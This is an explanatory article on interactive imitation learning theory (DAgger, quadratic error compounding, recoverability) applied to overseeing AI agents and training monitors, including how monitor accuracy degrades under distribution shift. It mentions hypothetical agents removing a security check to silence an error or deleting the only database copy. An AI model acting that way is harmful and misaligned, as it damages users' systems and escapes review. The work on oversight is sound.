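# What interactive imitation learning theory says about distribution shift in overseeing agents

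## Overseeing an agent as an imitation learning problem

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying a demonstrator that can already do it, such as a person steering a car or a slow planning program that works out good moves in a game. The system learns from examples to predict what the demonstrator does, usually without any score for its own performance. In interactive imitation learning, the system also acts on its own during training, and the demonstrator shows it what to do in the situations it reaches. Much of the theory developed through work on robots and simulated driving, where a small steering error soon leads to scenes that no demonstration contains.

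People who supervise AI agents are in much the same position. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. Each step changes what comes next, so the agent's actions determine which situations its supervisor has to judge. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in which a system was trained or judged and those it meets when it acts. The literature calls the system being corrected the learner, novice or student, and the source of corrections the expert, teacher or mentor. In oversight, the learner is the agent and the expert is the overseer, which may be a person or another model.

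Suppose a coding agent repairs bugs in a large program, and a human reviewer is responsible for its work. Each task takes 100 steps, a number chosen only for illustration. In a typical step the agent opens a file, searches for a function, edits a few lines or runs the tests, and at the end it submits its changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that public models are improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Because the unit is human completion time, as Fithian (2026) stresses in *On the estimation and validity of AI time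 horizons*, a time horizon does not convert into a number of agent steps. Still, a ten-hour job will generally give the reviewer more intermediate work to judge than a one-hour job.

### States, policies and costs

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) sets out notation that later papers still use. A state s is the situation before a step, and an action a is what the agent does in that state. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The overseer's policy is π*. The horizon T is the number of steps in one task, here 100.

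A policy in charge of a task produces some states often and others hardly ever. Let d_π^t be the distribution of states at step t when π has chosen every earlier action. The average of these over the whole task is the state distribution of π:

d_π = (d_π^1 + d_π^2 + … + d_π^T) / T

If 30 of the coding agent's 100 steps typically begin with a failing test on the screen, such states have a weight of 0.3 under d_π. A different agent, or the same agent after retraining, has a different d_π.

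Each action carries an expected immediate cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1. The total cost of a policy is the sum of these over the task, or equivalently

J(π) = T × (average of C(s, a), with s drawn from d_π and a chosen by π)

With T = 100, J(π) lies between 0 and 100, and an agent whose steps cost 0.02 on average has a total cost of 2. Coding tasks seldom define a cost for each step. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a verifier gives one pass or fail at the end, for instance by running a test suite on the finished patch. The same notation covers this case if the final step costs 1 when the agent fails and every other cost is 0. J(π) is then the probability that the agent fails the task.

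Often, though, nobody can write the cost function down. A test suite doesn't penalize a confusing variable name or the removal of a security check to make an error go away. But the reviewer can usually say which step they would have taken, so the theory replaces the unknown cost with a loss ℓ(s, π) that measures disagreement with the overseer. In its simplest form, the loss is 0 when the agent and the overseer choose the same action and 1 when they differ, and its average over a state distribution is the error rate ε. This error rate means little unless the distribution is specified, because the same coding agent might disagree with the reviewer on 1% of steps in histories taken from the reviewer's own work and on 15% of steps in histories it produced itself.

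The substitution holds for any cost function between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues bound J(π) by J(π*), the overseer's own cost, plus a term that grows with the error rate. Every such guarantee is therefore relative to the overseer. An agent that perfectly copies a careless reviewer has an error rate of zero but is just as careless as the reviewer. Disagreement can also overstate harm. If the agent searches the code with a different command from the overseer's and finds the same line, the loss is 1 even though the difference did no harm.

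Exact agreement is too crude a training signal for agents that write free text, so practitioners use the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the overseer's action. This loss also fits the theory. When the overseer has one definite action in a state and the agent gives it probability p, the chance of disagreement is 1 − p, which is never larger than −ln p. A low logarithmic loss therefore limits the error rate on the states that supplied the training data.

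A robot's state might be its position and speed. Li and colleagues define a language-model agent's state as the whole observable history of the task: the initial prompt, every action so far, and everything the environment returned. At step 60, the coding agent's state includes its 59 earlier actions, with any written reasoning, and the file contents and test results that followed them.

Under this definition, an agent's mistakes persist. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections (2025)* distinguishes shift in the surrounding environment from shift that enters through the agent's own output, since earlier turns are part of the input to the next. Suppose the agent writes at step 12 that a bug is in the date parser, when it is actually in the cache, and edits the parser. Undoing the edit restores the files, but the wrong diagnosis remains in the model's input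 for step 13 and every later step. Long histories almost never repeat word for word, so a label on one history is useful only if the agent generalises from it to similar ones.

### Offline and interactive learning

In offline imitation learning, the overseer provides a batch of demonstrations of their own work and, as *LazyDAgger* (2021) describes it, gives no further input while the policy learns. Behaviour cloning, the direct way to use these demonstrations, trains the agent to predict the overseer's action in each recorded state. In the notation above, it minimises the average of ℓ(s, π) over d_π*, the states the overseer visits. Once the agent is at work, though, the average that matters is over d_π, the states the agent itself visits.

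The two averages can diverge quickly. A competent reviewer fixing a bug reads the failing test, finds the faulty function, changes it and runs the tests again. A hundred such records contain very few histories in which someone has spent 20 steps rewriting the wrong module, so an agent that does this has few examples, if any, of how to recover. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) explains that an agent trained only on expert pairs never observes what follows from a choice the expert would not have made. In the worst case, the extra loss from behaviour cloning grows with the square of the horizon.

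Interactive learning collects labels on states the agent has reached. The agent works on a task, the overseer goes through the resulting history and notes what they would have done at each step, and the agent trains on those notes. The best-known procedure, data aggregation (DAgger), repeats this cycle and retrains the agent on all the labels gathered so far. The overseer provides the labels regardless of who chose the action that was carried out. Li and colleagues make this separation explicit by having a teacher model label every visited state, even at turns where the student's action is carried out.

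Interactive training is difficult because the state distribution d_π depends on the policy being trained, whereas ordinary statistical learning assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Ross and colleagues assume that one can only sample d_π, by running the policy. Each round of training changes the agent's behaviour, and so changes which states need labels. For example, once a reviewer has taught the agent to stop rewriting the wrong module, it may reach the right module and break something there, in histories that nobody has labelled yet. Interaction also takes up the reviewer's time, and offline demonstrations remain popular partly because they require the least work from the supervisor.

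### Three uses of a correction

In oversight, a correction can train the agent, train an automated monitor, or change who is in control during the task. The theory's terms refer to different things in each case.

| Use of the correction | Action | Label | State distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the agent | The agent's next step | The step the overseer would have taken | States from the agent's own runs |
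| Training a monitor | The monitor's verdict on a proposed step | The overseer's verdict on that step | Histories and proposed steps that arise when this agent works under this monitor |
| Taking over during a task | The step carried out, whoever chose it | The overseer's steps while in control | States that agent and overseer produce between them |

Training the agent is the textbook case, and it requires the reviewer to supply an action, not just an objection. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) has the teacher first judge whether the learner's action is suboptimal and only then give feedback, which may be the right action or just a direction in which to change the wrong one. For a robot arm, a direction is a vector. In software, the nearest equivalent is perhaps a review comment such as "this change touches too many files", which someone has to turn into a concrete step before it can serve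 as a label in the standard theory.

A monitor imitates the overseer, while a separate agent does the task. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watches a learning agent at every step and blocks catastrophic actions before they take effect. The person's decisions are used to train a classifier, the Blocker, which takes over the oversight once it performs well on held-out data. Recent monitors for language-model agents can do more than allow or block an action. For each proposed action, the guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) chooses between execution, a question and a refusal, and the agent waits for the guard's response before continuing.

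This use is attractive for a busy reviewer because verdicts are easier to give than replacement actions. However, the learner now only partly controls the state distribution. In the setting of Ross and colleagues, the environment stays fixed and only the learner's policy changes the distribution. A monitor faces new cases whenever its refusals lead the agent to act differently or a developer updates the agent. *Trial without Error* notes that the Blocker's inputs shift as the agent learns, and proposes further periods of human oversight as a remedy. The held-out test does not detect the problem, because the held-out cases come from the same period as the training cases. A monitor that agreed with the reviewer on 99% of last month's proposed edits could have an error rate above 1% once the agent changes.

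An overseer can also judge a step by whether intervening would help, even if they would have chosen a different step themselves. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses hindsight to label training data for coding agents, such as how the recorded run continued and how it turned out. The annotation also considers whether the agent could already recover by itself, so a clumsy step that the agent would soon have corrected can be labelled as one to allow. A monitor trained on these labels learns to imitate a judgement about when intervening helps, rather than the reviewer's own choice of step.

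In a takeover, the reviewer stops the agent, does some of the work and perhaps hands it back. No training has to follow, and the immediate question is the total cost of the two working together. If the records are used for training, the feedback in them is uneven. *MILE* (2025) contrasts methods in which the expert relabels a whole run, or parts chosen by an algorithm, with methods in which the expert intervenes at will. After a takeover at step 30, the record shows how a competent person recovers from the agent's first 30 steps, but not what the agent would have got wrong at step 50. The steps before the takeover have no explicit labels. Some methods treat the expert's silence during those steps as weak approval, which is reasonable if the reviewer was watching but misleading if they weren't.

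### What the mapping assumes

Applying the theory to oversight requires assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a driving game than in a software company. One is that the overseer is right. *RLIF* (2023) observes that interactive methods generally assume near-optimal interventions. The guarantees compare the agent with the overseer, so any error in the overseer's labels becomes part of the standard the agent is measured against.

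The basic algorithms also assume that the overseer looks at every state. Fifty runs of the coding agent contain 5,000 steps. Labelling them at one minute a step takes more than 80 hours, and one minute is quick for someone who has to understand the history first. Retraining then requires new runs.

How quickly the reviewer must respond depends on how the response is used. If it is used to train the agent, the reviewer can label histories days later and the state-action pairs are just as valid. A monitor's verdict or a takeover has to arrive before the proposed step takes effect, and the usual model assumes the agent waits for it. That model does not fit an agent that works faster than its reviewer reads, on a system that keeps changing during the review.

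The remaining premise is that mistakes can be repaired. The theory measures this by recoverability, u, which is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the overseer acts from then on. A bad edit to a file under version control has a small u, since the overseer can revert it and lose only a step or two. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, even a perfect overseer may be unable to do anything useful in the remaining steps, and u can approach T. Even that may understate the loss, because the notation caps the cost of any task at 100 and excludes any cost after the task ends.

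## How small errors compound over many steps

Behaviour cloning keeps disagreement low on the overseer's states, but the agent has to act in its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on what this mismatch can cost. If ε is the error rate on the overseer's state distribution d_π*, then for every cost function between 0 and 1

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

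A classifier with error rate ε that labels T unrelated photographs makes Tε mistakes on average. Imitation learning has an extra factor of T because one wrong action can lead to mistakes at every later step.

### Where the factors of T come from

The proof compares two runs of the same task, one by the overseer and one by the agent working alone, with the same random events in the environment. Suppose the overseer always takes the same action in a given state. At each step of the overseer's run, we record what the agent would have done in that state. The agent's own run reaches the same states as the overseer's until the first step where their choices differ.

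Let ε_t be the probability of a disagreement at step t of the reviewer's run, so that ε is the average of ε_1 to ε_T. The chance that the runs have separated by step t is at most ε_1 + … + ε_t, because the chance of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their chances. Until they separate, the runs cost the same. From then on the agent can cost at most 1 more per step than the reviewer. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε_1 + … + ε_t, and adding this up over the task gives

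J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Tε_1 + (T − 1)ε_2 + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the agent can make its first mistake, and the other is the number of steps on which that mistake can keep adding to the loss. The proof assumes the worst about every step after the first disagreement, because an error rate measured on the overseer's states doesn't show what the agent does in other states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to an overseer who sometimes picks among several actions at random. The error rate then becomes a distance between the agent's and the overseer's action probabilities.

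The sum in the middle of the derivation also shows that earlier mistakes can do more harm. In a 100-step task, a disagreement at step 1 can add 100 to the total loss, while one at step 100 can add only 1. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weighting for language models in long conversations, with the whole dialogue history as the state. Its example is a maths tutor that makes a small logical slip in its first turn. The student objects or gets confused, which creates a kind of dialogue history that never appeared in the tutor's error-free training data and makes further mistakes more likely.

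If a task is scored only pass or fail at the end, the error bound loses one factor of T. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to such tasks. Mistakes count only once, at the final step, so the agent's failure probability exceeds the overseer's by at most the probability that the two disagree at least once, which is at most Tε. For a coding agent with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 percentage points.

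Neither version of the bound is useful unless ε is very small. A task's total cost can't exceed T, so the T²ε bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/T. For example, a coding agent that agrees with the reviewer on 99% of the reviewer's own steps has no guarantee on a 100-step task. For the bound to guarantee an extra cost of at most 1 on that task, the agent could disagree on no more than one step in 10,000.

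The relevant T can be shorter than the task. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, T is best understood as an effective horizon that reflects how long one mistake can keep affecting later steps. If the reviewer restores the project and the agent's history to a sound state after every ten steps, the 100-step task becomes ten 10-step tasks, and at ε = 0.001 the bound falls from 10 to 10 × 10² × 0.001 = 1. This works only if the reset removes every consequence of the earlier mistakes, including wrong conclusions in the agent's notes.

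### Kääriäinen's sequence

A bound with a pessimistic proof may be far from anything that happens. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the quadratic growth is real. The task is to predict a sequence one output at a time from the output before. During training the input is always the correct previous output, and the predictor errs with probability ε. At test time the input is the predictor's own previous output. The expected number of mistakes over T outputs is

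T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

A simple process yields exactly this formula. Let every output be 0 or 1, and let the correct rule be to repeat the previous output. The predictor follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise flips. After one flip, every output is wrong until a second flip corrects it, even though the predictor follows the rule in between. Output t is wrong if the number of flips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Summing this over t from 1 to T gives the formula.

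With ε = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Horizon T | Mistakes if errors were independent (Tε) | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

At T = 100, the predictor makes 47 times as many mistakes as expected from its error rate. The count is about half the upper bound because the flips are spread evenly over the task, so a typical flip comes halfway through and causes mistakes only in the remaining half.

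An agent can reach the bound if its errors fall at the start. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which is the cost of an agent that goes wrong at the first step with probability εT and, if it does, incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows that a policy with error rate ε can be this bad, but not that training will produce such a policy.

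Rajaraman and colleagues therefore proved a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm. With N demonstrations in an environment of |S| states, no algorithm can guarantee an extra cost below the order of |S|T²/N. In states that the data never reached, the learner knows neither what the overseer would do nor where each action leads, and the proof constructs an environment in which a wrong guess is ruinous. The result holds even if the learner can act for itself and ask the overseer for the right action in every state it visits. Interaction on its own, then, does not remove the quadratic growth. (For policies trained with logarithmic loss, Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weaken the case for a quadratic penalty under further conditions.)

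### Errors on the agent's own states

A better guarantee needs an error rate from the states the agent actually visits and some limit on the damage that one mistake can do. Let ε now be the error rate on d_π, the agent's own state distribution, and let u be the recoverability of the task. Ross and colleagues show that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses a series of imaginary handovers. Let π_{1:t} be the policy in which the agent takes the first t steps and the overseer takes all the rest. Then π_{1:0} is the overseer working alone and π_{1:T} is the agent working alone. The difference between these two extremes is the sum of the differences between neighbouring policies in the series:

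J(π) − J(π*) = [J(π_{1:1}) − J(π_{1:0})] + [J(π_{1:2}) − J(π_{1:1})] + … + [J(π_{1:T}) − J(π_{1:T−1})]

The sum telescopes because its intermediate terms cancel. For the coding agent, one of the brackets compares a handover after step 40 with a handover after step 39. In both cases the agent takes the first 39 steps and the overseer takes steps 41 to 100. The only difference is who takes step 40, which begins in a state drawn from the agent's own distribution. The bracket contributes nothing if the agent and overseer would choose the same action in that state, and at most u otherwise. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the agent's error rate at that step, and the T brackets sum to at most uTε.

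This argument is exact until its last step, which replaces the actual damage with u. The agent's extra cost equals the number of its disagreements times their average extra cost. If the coding agent disagrees with the reviewer on five steps per task, and each disagreement takes two extra steps to repair, the extra cost is 10 steps. The bound may be much larger, because u is the worst case over everything the agent might do.

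### What recoverability measures

To define u exactly, let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s at step t and then letting the overseer act until the end. Recoverability is the smallest u for which

Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, π*) ≤ u

for every action a, every step t and every state s that the agent can reach at that step. Here Q_t(s, π*) is the cost if the overseer also chooses the action at step t. The definition describes how well the overseer can recover from a mistake. Whether the agent could recover alone doesn't enter into it.

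The bad edit under version control wastes two steps, the edit itself and the revert, so u = 2. With T = 100 and an error rate ε of 0.01 on the agent's own states, uTε is 2, whereas T²ε would be 100. According to Ross and colleagues, u is generally small when the overseer soon gets back to the states they would have been in without the mistake. For example, if the effect of a mistake halves with each step the overseer takes, the total damage is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, however long the task is.

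The wrong diagnosis at step 12, which blamed the date parser for a bug in the cache, is harder to classify. If an overseer takes over at step 13, checks the diagnosis and finds it false, they may lose only three or four steps, so u is small. The agent on its own may work on the parser for the remaining 88 steps. Nearly all of those steps count as disagreements, which raise ε instead of u. But if the overseer reads only the agent's summary and accepts the diagnosis, the mistake persists after the handover, and u can approach 88.

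Kääriäinen's sequence can be described in both of these ways. If the overseer knows the correct sequence and would correct a mistake at the next output, u is 1 and the error rate on the predictor's own states is 4.7%, so uTε is 4.7. If the overseer just repeats the previous output, the predictor disagrees with the overseer on only 0.1% of steps, but u is 100, so uTε is 10. Errors still compound when they are measured on the agent's own states, but the accumulated mistakes are then part of a quantity that the overseer can observe and that training on those states may reduce.

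Deleting the database is the worst case, since a deletion at step t can add T − t + 1 to the total cost. If an agent can do this at step 1, then u = T and uTε becomes T²ε. A single irreversible action available to the agent is enough to raise u for the whole task, even if every other mistake is easy to repair.

This also resolves the apparent conflict with the lower bound for interactive learners. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, explain that the earlier proof relied on a "bad" state from which the expert cannot return. If recoverability is assumed, a learner that can question the expert while acting achieves an extra cost of order u|S|T/N, up to logarithmic factors, while a learner with only recorded demonstrations can still incur a cost of order |S|T²/N. To avoid quadratic growth in T in the worst case, an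 overseer needs both access to the agent's own runs and a task in which mistakes can be repaired. With T = 100 and u = 2, having both reduces the number of runs needed for a given guarantee by a factor of roughly 50, ignoring constants.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Behaviour cloning often works well in practice, which seems at odds with a quadratic worst case. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes of covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of inputs (here, states) between training and use. The regimes depend on whether some policy the agent can learn matches the overseer exactly, in which case the problem is called realisable, and on whether the overseer's records cover the states the agent will reach.

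| Regime | Can the agent match the overseer? | Do the records cover the agent's states? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with unlimited data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, up to a factor C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε |

In the easy regime, more data and a flexible enough model drive ε to zero, so T²ε also goes to zero. Spencer and colleagues found that the field's standard benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored the full 500 points on the pole-balancing task CartPole and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the expert scored 4,487. The result was less clear on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where behaviour cloning scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186 and scores varied widely between runs. Success on such benchmarks is poor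 evidence about tasks where the agent can't match its overseer.

The middle regime, called Goldilocks, allows some unavoidable error but requires that no state be more than C times as common in the agent's work as in the overseer's. An error rate of ε on the overseer's states can then be at most Cε on the agent's states, and the telescoping argument bounds the extra cost by TCuε. If C = 5, u = 2 and ε = 0.001, a 100-step task has an extra cost of at most 1, where T²ε would allow 10. Spencer and colleagues also show that a learner with a simulator can remove the factor C without asking the overseer more questions. It runs its policy in the simulator to see which states it visits, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. They speculate that many real applications fall in the Goldilocks regime.

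In the hard regime, the agent reaches states that the records don't contain, so reweighting the records can't help and interaction with the overseer is necessary. Interaction is enough only if mistakes are recoverable. If the overseer needs k steps to recover from a mistake, data aggregation achieves an extra loss of order kTε, but every method may incur T²ε if recovery is impossible.

Someone overseeing a long-running language-model agent should usually expect the hard regime, because the agent is unlikely to match the overseer exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces such mismatches to differences in what the learner and expert can perceive and do. A human reviewer may remember last month's outage or a conversation with a customer, neither of which appears in the agent's input. When the overseer is another model that reads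 the same text, the difference in information is smaller, but a small agent may still be unable to reproduce a larger model's choices.

Coverage is the more serious difficulty. If the state is the entire history, the agent's probability of producing it divided by the overseer's is the product of the ratios for each action. If the agent is 10% more likely than the overseer to take each action, then after 100 steps the history is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as likely to come from the agent. C is then finite but useless, because TCuε is far larger than T²ε. The effective ratio may be much smaller for a narrow task such as filling in a standard form, because many details of the history don't affect the next decision. A reviewer can also reduce it by deliberately recording how they recover from mistakes. Relying on either would be optimistic for open-ended software work.

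Compounding can be worse when the learner's input includes its own earlier actions. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns from a human driver that braking at one moment predicts braking at the next. This is almost always right in recordings of the human driving. But when the car drives itself, braking once by mistake leads it to brake again, and it keeps braking. A language-model agent that reads its own earlier turns can fall into the same loop. After it has edited the date parser five times, its history resembles that of someone with good reason to edit the parser, so it may do so again.

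### What a test on the overseer's records can miss

Suppose a developer tests three coding agents on held-out records of a reviewer's work on 100-step tasks, and each agrees with the reviewer on 99% of steps. The first agent errs at random on 1% of steps and never recovers from a mistake, so when it does a 100-step task on its own, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average. The second errs only on the first step of each record, but it also never recovers, so on its own it gets all 100 steps wrong. The third errs only on the last step, so it gets one step wrong. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound T²ε is 100 for all three agents, and it holds for all of them only because no agent can get more than 100 steps wrong.

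Ordinary checks for overfitting don't reveal the difference. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes a learner that steers a car in a video game from screen images. Its error on held-out images was close to its training error, yet it drove off the road three or four times per lap. More demonstrations didn't fix this. The failures soon fell almost to zero when the teacher corrected the learner on images from its own driving, with the same number of labelled examples. Researchers have since measured a similar drift in coding agents.

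To estimate the error rate ε in uTε, the reviewer has to label states from the agent's own runs, but a random sample is enough. Ten randomly chosen steps from each of 50 runs give 500 labels, which take about eight hours at a minute each. The fraction of errors among them is an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate. The estimate applies only to the version of the agent that produced the runs, because retraining changes the state distribution d_π.

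Running an agent in a simulated environment brings back a form of the original problem. Wang and colleagues show that differences between simulated and real users accumulate over a conversation just as policy errors do, with early differences weighted by the number of turns remaining. In one example, an agent proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject it and ask for a revision, but a simulated user may accept it with a compliment. The rest of the test then takes place in a conversation that no real user would have continued.

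## Data aggregation and the no-regret guarantee

Retraining changes which states an agent reaches, so data aggregation (DAgger) repeats the labelling and training over many rounds. Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least one of the resulting agents has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself.

### The DAgger procedure

DAgger runs for N rounds. Let π̂_i be the agent at the start of round i. Each round has four steps:

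1. The agent works on one or more tasks, and the overseer may choose some of the actions.
2. The overseer labels every state in the resulting histories with the action they would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these labels to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains the next agent, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole collection.

After the last round, the developer tests the agents and keeps the best one.

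A mixing weight β_i decides who acts while the histories are being produced. At each point in a task, the overseer's action goes ahead with probability β_i, and otherwise the agent's does. The resulting mixed policy is

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

Ross and colleagues typically set β_1 = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, β_i can shrink gradually or drop straight to 0. If it halves every round, the reviewer of the 100-step coding tasks takes about 50 of the steps in each task in round 2, 25 in round 3 and fewer than one from round 8 on.

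Sharing control helps early on, when a poor agent would otherwise fill the data with states that better agents never reach. In tests on the video game Super Mario Bros., early agents spent much of their time stuck against the same obstacle. The choice between halving β_i each round and dropping it to 0 after the first round mattered little there: the character travelled 3,030 units on average with the first schedule and 2,980 with the second, through stages of about 4,250. Agents learned noticeably more slowly when β_i fell by only a tenth each round. The theorem requires only that the average of β_1 to β_N goes to zero as N grows.

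### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

The proof treats the rounds of DAgger as a problem in online learning, where a player must commit to an answer before seeing how good it is. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the subject with a guessing game. In each round, the player names a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals another, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The opponent may choose numbers to increase the player's loss, so later numbers need not resemble earlier ones. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single guess in hindsight. A method is called no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

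Follow-the-Leader is the strategy of playing whatever would have done best so far, which in the guessing game is the average of the numbers already revealed. Its regret after N rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln N whatever the opponent does, or about 0.03 per round when N = 1,000. Orabona shows that a player who could include the current number in the average before guessing would do at least as well as the best fixed guess. The real player's average lacks only that number. One number moves an average of t numbers by an amount of order 1/t, so over N rounds these differences add up to a total that grows only logarithmically.

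The argument fails for some other losses. Suppose the player chooses x between −1 and 1 and the loss is z times x, where z is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. The leader alternates between 1 and −1 too, and is at the wrong end of the range every time. Playing it incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while always choosing 0 would incur no loss. The squared loss prevents such jumps because it is strongly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. When many such losses have been added together, adding one more moves the lowest point of the sum only slightly.

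In DAgger, the player's choice in round i is a whole policy. The loss of any policy π in that round is its disagreement with the overseer on the states that the round produced:

ℓ_i(π) = average of ℓ(s, π), with s drawn from d_{π_i}

Training on all labels so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over ℓ_1 to ℓ_i, which is Follow-the-Leader. In ℓ_i(π), the mixed policy π_i determines the states, and π supplies the answers that are scored. When β_i = 0, π_i is the current agent π̂_i, so ℓ_i(π̂_i) is the agent's error rate on its own states, which is the quantity the bound uTε requires. If every round used the overseer's states instead, all the loss functions would be identical, and low regret would amount to good behaviour cloning.

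Each new agent changes the next loss function in a way that nobody can compute beforehand. A regret bound still applies because it holds for every sequence of losses with the required shape.

### The guarantee, line by line

Let e_i be the error rate of agent π̂_i on its own states. The best of N agents is no worse than their average:

min e_i ≤ (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N

The labels, however, come from the mixed policy's states. In a run of T steps, the overseer takes no step at all with probability (1 − β_i)^T, and those runs look exactly like the agent's own. The probability that the overseer takes at least one step is at most Tβ_i. If ℓ_max is the largest possible loss on one step, switching from the mixed policy's states to the agent's can therefore change the average loss by at most 2ℓ_max Tβ_i, and by no more than 2ℓ_max in any case:

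e_i ≤ ℓ_i(π̂_i) + 2ℓ_max × min(1, Tβ_i)

The remaining losses are the ones that Follow-the-Leader controls. Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy in the learnable class could have had over all N rounds, and let γ_N be the average regret. By the definition of regret,

[ℓ_1(π̂_1) + … + ℓ_N(π̂_N)] / N = ε_N + γ_N

Putting the three lines together gives

min e_i ≤ ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max / N) × [min(1, Tβ_1) + … + min(1, Tβ_N)]

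For 100-step tasks and the halving schedule, the first seven rounds each add 1 to the last bracket, and all later rounds together add less than 1.6. With ℓ_max = 1, mixing then adds about 17/N to the bound. If β_i drops to 0 after the first round, mixing adds 2/N.

The best agent's error rate can now take the place of ε in uTε. Once N is large enough for the regret and mixing terms to add only a constant to the total cost,

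J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T.

For the coding agent, let T = 100 and u = 2, and suppose that some policy could have matched the reviewer on all but 0.5% of the states from all rounds, so ε_N = 0.005. After enough rounds, the best agent's extra cost is at most about 1. For an agent trained by behaviour cloning to an error rate of 0.001 on the reviewer's states, the bound is T²ε = 10, even though that error rate is five times lower. With these values of T and u, data aggregation has the better guarantee as long as ε_N is below 0.05. If the agent can delete the only copy of the database, u rises to 100 and the bound for ε_N = 0.005 becomes 50. These are upper bounds, and either agent might do much better in practice.

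### Rounds and labels

With a strongly convex loss, γ_N shrinks like 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, so N must be of order uT to keep the term uTγ_N constant. In the example, that is about 200 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. This count assumes unlimited runs in each round, so that training uses the exact loss functions.

With only m runs per round, ε_N becomes the lowest training error on the sampled histories, and sampling adds another term to the error bound:

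ℓ_max × √(2 ln(1/δ) / (mN))

The bound then holds with probability 1 − δ. For this term to add no more than 1 to the total cost, the number of runs mN must be at least 2u²T² ln(1/δ) when ℓ_max = 1. With T = 100, u = 2 and 95% confidence, that is about 240,000 runs and 24 million labels, or 400,000 hours of work at a minute per label. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce the dependence on T from quadratic to nearly linear. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the DAgger bounds as resting on assumptions about regret and achievable loss, without guaranteeing performance on finite data. That description is slightly too strong, because the finite-sample theorem does provide a guarantee, but the guarantee requires too many labels to be a practical basis for a labelling budget.

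The original DAgger experiments needed far less. In the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, each round was one lap with about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the agent no longer fell off the track. On a handwriting task, where each predicted letter helps to predict the next, DAgger got 85.5% of characters right, compared with 83.6% for training that always supplied the correct previous letter. The kart's controller was a linear function of the pixels in a small image, and the track never changed, so this result doesn't indicate how many rounds a coding agent would need.

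### Which agent the theorem covers

The guarantee applies to the best agent in the sequence. Each agent has its own state distribution, so comparing them fairly to find the best one requires fresh runs and fresh labels for each. Choosing an agent at random avoids this comparison. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) states its guarantee for a policy that picks one of the N agents at random before each task and uses it throughout. This guarantee is an average over the random choice. If 190 of 200 agents never err and ten err on 10% of steps, the average error rate is 0.005, but one task in 20 goes to an agent whose bound on extra cost is 20.

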